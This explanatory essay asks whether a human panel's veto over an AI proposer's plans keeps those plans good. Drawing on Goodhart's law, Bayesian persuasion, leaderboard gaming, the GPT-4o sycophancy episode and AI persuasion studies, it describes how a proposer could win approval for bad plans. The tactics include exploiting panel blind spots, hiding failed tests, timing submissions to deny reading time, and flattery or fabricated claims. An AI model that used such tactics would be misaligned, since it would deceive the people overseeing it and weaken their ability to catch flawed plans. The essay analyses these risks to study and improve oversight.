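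Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new photographs than earlier ones. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the losses came from researchers fitting their models to the old photographs, later models should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, although they could not rule out that reusing the old test had caused about the same loss for every model.

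*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test set during the competition and uses the other part for the final ranking. The two scores were usually very close, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, any effect of fitting the public part was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The competitions with large gaps had badly divided data or very small test sets, one with only 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

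Blum and Hardt had already suggested an explanation for results like these, that researchers who respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, that submitted models are much alike. A thousand similar models make many of the same mistakes, so they have fewer chances to benefit from luck than a thousand unrelated ones.

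Allouah and Duchi reply that the first explanation works best when everyone agrees on what counts as best. Developers of language models now follow many scores, so the good experience with single-score leaderboards may not carry over. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

The Kaggle results are evidence against the general argument about resubmission, whose fourth premise was that a capable proposer may find it easier to produce something that passes than something good. In these competitions, as Roelofs and colleagues remark, contestants seem to have found it easier to make real progress than to fit the test to any great extent. But unlike a grid panel, the competitions used tests with thousands of items and mostly correct answers.

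### How a panel differs from a test set

The main weakness of a competition's test set is sampling noise, which shrinks as the test grows and doesn't carry over to new items. A panel's blind spots do carry over from one plan to the next, so a proposer that has learned to exploit one keeps its advantage on later projects. Fresh test items exposed Blum and Hardt's random guesser immediately, but a new panel with the same blind spots might approve the grid plan again.

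*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found lasting errors of this kind in a simulated conference. One language model reviewed papers and another revised the rejected ones in response to the reviews, for up to six rounds. The revisions raised the scores, and human judges agreed that the papers had improved. But the reviewer was biased towards the writing style of language models and against critical statements, such as discussions of risk or fairness. It kept giving low scores to some human-written papers containing such statements through several revisions, although human judges considered the papers valuable.

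In the first round, the reviewer preferred a language model's papers to human papers on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and preferred the human papers in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. The system that wrote the winning papers had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. An author who studied this reviewer's verdicts would learn to write a better paper, but also to cut the paragraph about risks.

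A panel also has an advantage over a test set because it can learn. Members who caught a lease in the second plan will look for leases in the third. They can compare versions and ask why a figure has moved from the summary to an appendix. They can also become more suspicious as rejections accumulate, as the earlier calculation suggests they should. What the proposer has learned about the panel therefore goes out of date. But the panel learns mostly about the kinds of flaw it has already caught, so the flaws it is worst at spotting may go unnoticed the longest.

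### Whether to give reasons

A panel that never explains its rejections gives a proposer little to exploit, but it also makes good plans harder to find. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback helps language models by giving them up to five attempts at each task, either independently or with feedback after each failure. On one set of specialist reasoning problems, models solved at most about 14% of tasks with independent attempts. With criticism after each failure, the best model solved 50%.

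Not every model used the feedback well. Some resubmitted the same answer, and others fixed every fault the feedback mentioned but broke something that had been right. Criticism tended to help much more when the critic could see the grading criteria.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from better work and how much from a better fit to the checker. A model succeeded when it passed the check, and the most useful feedback drew on the same tests or criteria as the check. In programming tasks, a report of a failed test could include the expected output. A model might use that report to find its mistake, or it might just write a program that produces that output.

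The grid panel faces the same difficulty. If it rejects a plan for costing too much but gives no reason, an honest proposer has to guess what was wrong and may cut reliability instead. If the panel says the plan cost too much, an honest proposer can reduce the cost, but any proposer also learns that the members look at cost. If the panel adds that it took its figure from the construction budget, an honest proposer can show the lifetime cost as well, and a less honest one can lease equipment to keep the expense out of that budget. The panel can't explain itself only to honest proposers, because it usually doesn't know which kind it has.

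Detailed reasons also reveal what the panel missed. If the panel in the earlier example lists all six flaws it can see in the first draft, a proposer that has identified all ten can infer which four the panel missed. An honest proposer would fix those too, but one aiming only for approval could leave them in.

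## Why might the plan that wins approval not be a good plan?

The quality of the approved plan depends on what kinds of errors the panel makes and how the proposer finds the plans it submits.

### Three ways for approval and quality to part

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in 1975, about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. It describes a decision-maker who cannot observe the true goal and so permits anything that scores above a threshold on some measure. The grid panel is in roughly the same position.

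*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is imperfect. If the panel ranked two hundred grid plans, the top one would probably be good, but it would tend to be somewhat worse than it looked, because luck probably helped it reach the top. Perhaps the members liked its maps or overlooked a cost.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a pattern that holds for ordinary plans fails for unusual ones. Suppose the members have learned that grids with more links between regions cope better with storms. That may be true of every grid they have seen, but a plan with fifty times as many links might let one fault spread across the country. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two kinds to the difference between interpolation (estimating values between known points) and extrapolation (estimating values beyond them). Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the pattern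 can break down suddenly.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires somebody with different goals who knows how the panel judges. Suppose the proposer wants to build as much as possible. It prepares clear maps and thorough answers only for its largest grids, so a panel that favours well-prepared plans ends up favouring large ones. Clear maps are unrelated to size across all possible plans, but the proposer created a connection by choosing what to submit.

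Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a *causal* kind of Goodhart's law. If careful engineers tend to write long safety chapters, the panel may come to trust long safety chapters, and a proposer can then win approval by adding one to a careless plan.

A panel that knows how accurate its judgements usually are can correct for regressional Goodhart by marking every plan down. The same correction would fail in the other cases, because it would be based on ordinary plans that nobody had designed to exploit the panel.

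### Approval as quality plus error

A simple model shows how much regressional Goodhart costs. Let *Q* be a plan's quality and *E* the panel's error, which is positive if the plan looks better than it is. The plan's approval level is then

*A* = *Q* + *E*

and the panel accepts any plan whose *A* reaches a certain bar. Suppose *Q* and *E* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average plan then has a quality of 0. If a plan has approval level *a*, its expected quality is *a*/2, because *Q* and *E* vary equally and each accounts on average for half of the total.

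The panel therefore overrates the plans it likes, but it is still right to prefer them. A plan with an approval level of 2 has an 8% chance of being worse than average, while a plan with an approval level of 4 has a 0.2% chance.

Errors may also depend on quality. For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the share of a very high approval level that quality accounts for as

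(Var(*Q*) + *c*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*) + 2*c*)

where *c* is the covariance, a measure of how far quality and error rise together. If quality varies more than error does, this share is positive whatever the value of *c*. It can turn negative only if the errors vary more than quality and strongly favour bad plans. But a panel like that would be misleading on ordinary plans too, and people would do better to reverse its verdicts. As long as everything follows a bell curve, then, a higher bar cannot turn a useful panel into a harmful one.

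### When a few errors are enormous

The bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible, so it may understate how wrong the panel can be. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains a trick, a feature that adds ten points to its approval level without changing its quality. A blind proposer draws plans at random until one reaches the bar.

| Bar for approval | Average quality of accepted plans, no tricks | Average quality, one plan in 1,000 has a trick | Share of accepted plans with a trick |
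|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 6% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.55 | 30% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.45 | 83% |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.04 | 99% |

A stricter panel always gets better plans when none of them contain tricks, but when some do, a panel that raises its bar from 3 to 5 to be safe gets much worse ones. Fewer plans are good enough to pass as the bar rises, while nearly all the plans with a trick still do. In the earlier example, strictness made approvals more reliable because it kept out a larger share of the bad plans than of the good ones, whereas here it keeps out a larger share of the good ones.

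If no trick could add more than ten points, quality would start to rise again at a bar of about 7, as the panel began to reject the worse plans that used a trick. But under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, there may always be rarer and larger tricks. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if quality and error are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of accepted plans falls back to the average for all plans as the bar rises. This happens because a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from excellent quality.

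If the error has a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted plans instead rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues say their set-up could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The same set-up also describes a blind proposer that keeps drawing plans until the panel accepts one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied cases where quality has an upper limit. When the measure used for selection has one type of heavy-tailed error, stricter selection first raises the average quality of the selected proposals and then sharply lowers it. They suggest that in such cases, if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, picking from less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive, and that picking safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

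El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 ways of recommending content to a user. The measure underestimated how far the recommendations would change the user's tastes, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best method scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the method that scored highest on the measure got only 986. They don't regard this toy example as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a measure can be accurate for most options and badly wrong about the one it ranks highest.

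The result can be even worse if the largest errors in judging plans occur on the worst ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected quality of the selected proposal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

Nobody seems to know whether a human panel's errors have heavy tails. The closest evidence comes from reward models, AI systems that learn to predict how people would rate an answer. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, in which case light tails may not be enough to ensure that the highest-scoring options are good. In one of their examples, scores are exact for very good and very bad options but have large errors for middling ones, so middling options score highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model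 Overoptimization* (2022) found that true quality fell under strong selection for a reward model's score, although the models it studied were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

To show what such extreme proposals might look like, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an evil superintelligence that can act only by designing future worlds and showing them to people. People can inspect each design however they like, and if they approve one, the system carries it out faithfully. It can do harm only by choosing which designs to present.

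Armstrong argued that this would be enough opportunity, because a whole world is far more complicated than any inspection of it. The system can make everything the inspectors will look at attractive and put the harm elsewhere. He called the result a *siren world*. A siren version of the grid plan might meet all the panel's criteria but let one operator cut off any city through a combination of settings that no member would think to examine.

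Armstrong then dropped the assumption of an evil system. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds for the one inspectors like best could find one even if nobody intended harm. Armstrong granted that good worlds might be more common than siren worlds, which need both the harm and the means of hiding it. But he saw another danger in *marketing worlds*, where everything serves to impress the inspector. These contain no hidden malice but may still be terrible to live in. People who are really happy don't spend their days proving it to a possible observer, so a world of puppets acting happy could easily look happier than theirs.

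A marketing version of the grid plan would include an impressive control room and a personal reply to each of 40,000 objectors, both funded from the maintenance budget, which is dull to read about. Searching for approval seems more likely to produce this kind of plan than a siren plan, because no one has to hide anything or intend to harm the country.

Armstrong did not think that more checks would solve the problem. If a design has to pass a summary, an automated audit and a human inspection, the search will favour designs that pass the first two and persuade the inspector. His argument is convincing for an unlimited search but too pessimistic for a limited one. Suppose two checks are each vulnerable only to a different trick, and each trick appears independently in one plan in a thousand. Only one plan in a million then has both tricks. A search through 10,000 plans would have about a 1%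 chance of finding such a plan, while a search through a billion would find about a thousand.

### A bar instead of a contest

One objection to applying this argument to a veto is that the process stops at the first plan the panel finds acceptable, rather than searching for the most approvable one. Armstrong's warning was about searches that maximise. He thought that choosing at random among acceptable worlds would probably turn out well, and he also suggested picking the best of a limited sample. When a reader proposed taking the first acceptable world instead, he agreed that this was better.

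The model with tricks supports him. With the bar at 3, a blind proposer needs about 56 plans on average before one passes. The plan that passes has a 6% chance of containing a trick, and its quality averages 1.66. If the proposer instead drafts a thousand plans and submits the one with the highest approval level, the chance of a trick rises to 63% and the average quality falls to about 1. The panel and the stock of plans are the same in both cases, but the first search usually ends before it reaches a plan with a trick.

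This protection depends on where the plans come from. Armstrong suggested that people could limit the search to combinations of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which give about 33 million possible futures. He added the crucial condition that none of the options should be an AI system that itself optimises for passing the inspection. The same condition applies to the grid. If the proposer has already tested a million drafts on its own model of the panel, the first plan the members see is the one that did best in a selection they don't know about. They may accept it immediately, and then they would have no run of rejections to alert them to the selection.

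A strategic proposer also doesn't have to submit the most approvable plan. It can choose its favourite among the plans that will pass. If it wants a reliable and affordable grid, this does no harm and may do a lot of good. But if its aims conflict with the panel's, so that its favourite is the worst plan that will pass, the bar puts almost no limit on how bad that plan can be, because it only tests how good the plan looks to the panel. Of a million drafts, about a thousand contain the trick, and practically all of those reach a bar of 3. The worst of the thousand will typically have a quality of about −3.2, lower than 999 out of 1,000 plans drawn at random.

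The objection therefore works well for a blind proposer but fails for a strategic one with hostile aims. Many real systems would fall between the two. For example, a system may have no aims that conflict with the panel's and never try to predict its votes, but still produce plans that appeal to the panel because its developers trained it on human approval.

### Bad plans without deception

The alignment writer Charlie Steiner worried about this case. He argued that honesty about its plans and a human veto are not enough to make a powerful AI safe if developers produced it by selecting for approval. That process may produce a system that has no secret goals but sincerely wants something people like the sound of, and is very good at explaining it.

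Steiner expected approved plans to go wrong in two ways. In the simpler one, people leave something they need out of their request, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that he needed to eat. The grid panel asks for the cheapest reliable supply. The proposer offers a plan that closes the small generators beside rural hospitals, and lists every closure in the summary. Every statement in the plan is true, and the members approve it because nobody thinks to ask what the hospitals will do when the main line fails. Steiner pointed out that true statements in the right order can convince people of too many things, and that reviewers may feel pressure to judge by respectable measures that leave out much of what matters.

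Steiner's other case involves plans that leave important decisions for later. Suppose a grid plan sets up an automated authority that revises its own aims every year in response to consumers' behaviour. The panel might approve of each step of this process but dislike where it leads. Steiner compared the process to rivers that all run into the Atlantic. If many different starting points lead to the same place, the result preserves little of what people wanted at the start.

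Critics may ask by what standard a plan is bad if people understood it and honestly approved. Steiner replied that approval at one moment is only one indication of what people value. Others include how they behave, what they enjoy and what they would approve of later. Strong selection for present approval can produce a plan that wins approval but does poorly by all these other indications.

That reply works well for the hospitals. The members would have rejected the plan had they thought about the main line, so this is an ordinary false approval, though nobody lied. The automated authority is a harder case, because if the members foresaw where it would lead and still approved, the plan meets their own standard, and anyone who calls it bad must appeal to a different one. Steiner also admitted that his target was something of a straw man, since no group in AI safety proposes to solve deception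 and then simply optimise for approval. His argument is most useful as a warning that even an honest proposer may come from a process that favours approval over quality.

### Private tests before a public vote

AI companies already compete for human approval on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the site.

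To test how much this practice could help a company, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A company allowed to publish the higher score in each pair benefits from luck when the copies are identical, and from both luck and real differences when the versions differ.

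LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 versions raises the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggested gains of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena objected that those figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary.

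LMArena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, the regressional part of the problem, but they don't remove any bias that the voters share. Singh and colleagues looked for such a bias by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data, then testing them on Arena questions and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against a rival model on Arena questions | MMLU score |
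|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge, and the score on MMLU fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that the win-rate test used 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so it does not show how human voters would respond. The experiment suggests that a company can win far more comparisons without improving its model more broadly. The fall on MMLU was too small to suggest that the model gets worse.

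The two sides disagree partly about what the votes are for. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true to the extent that people's quick choices between two answers reflect what is good for them.

### An update that users liked

In one well-known case, approval and quality diverged. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

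The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

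This is close to what Armstrong predicted about adding checks, although one check did work here and the company overruled it. User ratings had helped train the model, and user reactions then helped decide whether to release it, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that the ratings had encouraged. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the model differently.

In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces in part, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Steiner's distinction between present and future approval applies here, because a user may enjoy flattering answers at the time and later regret relying on them.

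### Training models to win ratings

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured a similar trade-off directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict when a user of the company's chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. Users do this for only about one message in a thousand, but hearts seemed a sensible measure of satisfaction because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The predictions were also accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to win hearts, predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

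Han and colleagues then trained three versions, changing only the weight given to hearts and not the weights for helpfulness and safety. They tested the three on real users, with at least a million prompts each. A moderate weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a heavier weight by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further under the heavier weight. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and with too much weight on hearts it tended to end answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

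Hearts and helpfulness generally went together in this study, and the moderate version lost only a little helpfulness, so the result fits the milder forms of Goodhart's law better than the catastrophic one. It also shows why a good record offers only limited reassurance. The 0.95 correlation measured how well the reward model predicted hearts for models that nobody had trained to win them, so it doesn't show how well hearts track helpfulness once models are trained to win them.

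*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar experience with commercial chatbots. Models that predicted users' thumbs-up ratings agreed closely with the developers' main measure of quality, but were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom rewarded a clarifying question. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, which exploits their weaknesses less than training on them directly would.

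People do not always reward more flattery, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of one language model by varying its instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the standard version and 8.7% for a version told to flatter and agree.

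Naveed and Fain then ran two studies of about 200 people each, one on discussing policy and one on revising emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the most flattering version significantly higher than the standard one, and the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly between versions. A developer who used these ratings as a veto would tend to reject the accurate version, but would have little reason to prefer the most flattering version over the standard one.

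All these ratings came from people using a chatbot, often within seconds. A panel that spends weeks on a grid plan should be harder to please with a cheerful tone, though it also has far more to check. The proposer may also have more effective ways than flattery to win the panel's approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially when training rewarded models only for changing people's beliefs. Rewards that also depended on how a model persuaded, together with better guidance and a stronger starting model, could reduce such behaviour and make the model more persuasive.

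## Can the proposer change the judge instead of the plan?

After a rejection, a proposer can revise its plan or try to influence the nine people who voted against it. In the calculations so far, the panel's way of judging was mostly fixed. But a plan comes with summaries, explanations and answers to questions, and these can change what the members believe, what they worry about and how carefully they read. Some of this influence helps, because members judge better when they learn something relevant, but it does harm when the same methods would win approval for a bad plan just as easily.

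### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A proposer *informs* the panel when it tells the members something true and relevant and lets them weigh it. It *persuades* them when it argues for a conclusion. Manipulation is harder to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reasoning; the second, as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a misplaced focus of attention; and the third, as pressure short of force, such as nagging.

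Each account has trouble with some cases. Nagging doesn't trick anyone and is hardly a hidden influence. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects work partly on the feelings, yet they seem fair. Moti Gorin, one of the philosophers Noggle discusses, describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. This suggests that a practical test for a veto is whether a given way of influencing the panel would work equally well for a bad plan.

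A proposer could truthfully say that a grid plan would keep a town supplied with power 99% of the time, or that the town would have no power for nearly four days a year. Noggle gives the similar case of a surgeon who can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon has to choose some wording, but Noggle argues that the choice can still be manipulative. Noggle's comparison is a crowded subway train, where some bumping is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door. Similarly, a proposer that tries out many true wordings and keeps the one most likely to win votes is doing more than making an unavoidable choice.

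A deadline can inform the panel, deceive it or pressure it. A proposer that says a supplier's price expires on Friday is giving the panel useful information if that's true and lying if it isn't. The case is harder when the price does expire on Friday, but the proposer has had the plan ready for a month and submits it on Wednesday. Everything it says is true, but the members don't have time to read the appendices, which makes them more likely to approve a plan with flaws that the appendices would reveal.

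An appeal to a panel member's politics can also be legitimate or not. If she has campaigned for rural jobs and the plan would create some, the proposer should tell her about them. The political theorist Keith Dowding would rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept. That seems too strict for an AI proposer, because a plan's quality depends on what the panel values, not what the proposer values. But if the proposer mainly tells her that a party she dislikes opposes the plan, that would sway her almost regardless of what the plan contained.

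Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and some doubt that one exists. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. For a veto, the main problem is influence that gets bad plans approved. This concern is narrower than the ethics of manipulation, because a proposer that nagged the panel into accepting an excellent plan might wrong the members without causing a false approval.

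### An objective that includes the panel

A proposer may end up manipulating the panel even if nobody intended it to. In *User maximization*, a short Arbital page from 2016, Yudkowsky pointed out that if designers tell an AI system to maximise a quantity that depends partly on what a user does, they have also told it to optimise the user. His example is a system that maximises the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. It can get better at following instructions, or it can get the user to give easier ones. The second option exists because the instructions are a variable in the formula instead of a constant.

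For the grid, let *x* be the plan and *m* everything the proposer tells the panel about it. A proposer built to win approval chooses *x* and *m* to maximise

P(panel accepts | *x*, *m*)

Suppose a plan would fail in a severe ice storm and has a 20% chance of passing. The proposer could raise that chance to 60% either by redesigning the lines or by convincing the members that such storms are too rare to matter. The two options are equally good by this objective, and the second may take an afternoon instead of a year.

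One response is to remove the panel from the formula and score *x* against a standard that the members wrote down before the proposer told them anything. But the members' first opinions may be wrong. If they overestimate the risk of ice storms and the proposer has better weather records, it should be able to correct them. The designers therefore need to let the proposer change the panel's beliefs, but it is hard to reward only the changes that make those beliefs more accurate.

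Yudkowsky's point is about what an objective rewards, so it doesn't show that any particular system will manipulate people. A system may be unable to, or its training may have led it to behave differently.

### A prosecutor who never lies

A proposer that chooses the tests can gain a lot even if it says nothing false, conceals nothing and faces perfectly rational judges. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

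Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get an incriminating result.
2. So do 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, while the investigation clears the other 40.
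3. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough, so the judge convicts all 60.

The prosecutor has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60% without lying, and the judge knows exactly what he is doing. She still convicts because, after an incriminating result, acquitting would be wrong just as often as convicting. She gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

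He cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A rational judge's estimates of guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal her initial estimate of 30%. If she convicts a share *p* of defendants at an estimate of 50% and acquits the rest at 0%, then 0.5*p* = 0.3, so *p* is 0.6.

Now suppose that one grid plan in five is good and that the panel accepts any plan at least as likely to be good as bad. The proposer chooses the tests the panel relies on. The test that gets the most plans accepted passes every good plan and a quarter of the bad ones. It might simulate the grid through ordinary winters but not severe ones. Of 100 plans, 20 good ones and 20 bad ones pass, so the panel accepts 40% of plans, and half of those are bad.

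The panel can protect itself by demanding stronger evidence. If it accepts only plans that are at least 80% likely to be good, the proposer's best test can pass at most 5 of the 80 bad plans, and the panel accepts 25% of all plans. In general, if a share *b* of plans are good and the panel accepts only plans whose probability of being good is at least *c*, the proposer can win approval for at most a share *b*/*c*.

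This limit holds even if the proposer retests a rejected plan, provided the panel sees every result and knows how each test works. The limit disappears if the proposer can hide failures. Suppose each bad plan has an independent one-in-four chance of passing each new test, and the proposer runs five tests but reports only a pass. About 76% of bad plans would pass at least once. The panel would think the plans it accepted were 50% likely to be good, when the true figure was about 25%.

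To design his investigation, the prosecutor also needs to know what share of defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. That rate would mean 20% of defendants were guilty if earlier prosecutors used investigations of the kind just described, but 40% if the investigations always revealed the truth. A proposer that knows only how often the panel has approved proposals faces the same uncertainty.

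### How well AI systems persuade

The members of a real panel are not perfectly rational, and a proposer can talk to them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 40% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

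Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

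One method in the study resembles selection for approval. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's opinion most. For models with openly available weights, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had told these models to lie. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive, so the inaccuracies were probably a by-product of making more claims.

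*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they could earn cash prizes.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's advantage over them, in points |
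|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

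Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This is worrying by the test suggested earlier, even though the method looks like informing, because a system can also produce many plausible claims for a bad plan.

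Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for elections, but less so for a panel vote that starts construction, because a mistaken belief only has to last until the vote.

However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that the versions of an AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures on a real petition. In the second of its two studies, a conversation with the AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address. Instructing the AI to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated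 among people who already supported the cause.

Voting to accept a plan is also an action, so a proposer might win a member's vote without much changing their opinion of the plan. Members who already lean towards a yes may be the easiest to move. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and the people in all these experiments were paid to talk to an AI for a few minutes, while a panel has weeks, documents and colleagues to consult. Expertise may protect members less than one would hope, since in the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more.

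### Training on human approval

A proposer may also become persuasive through its training, before the panel sees any of its proposals. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

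The evaluators approved the trained models' work more often, although it was barely more accurate. They accepted 41% of the models' wrong answers before the models were trained and 65% afterwards. With a different reward model, the figure rose from 47% to 70%, and for wrong programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests the evaluators tried.

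Later work cast doubt on what had caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the texts so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the texts. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with full texts and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened texts, it stayed close to chance.

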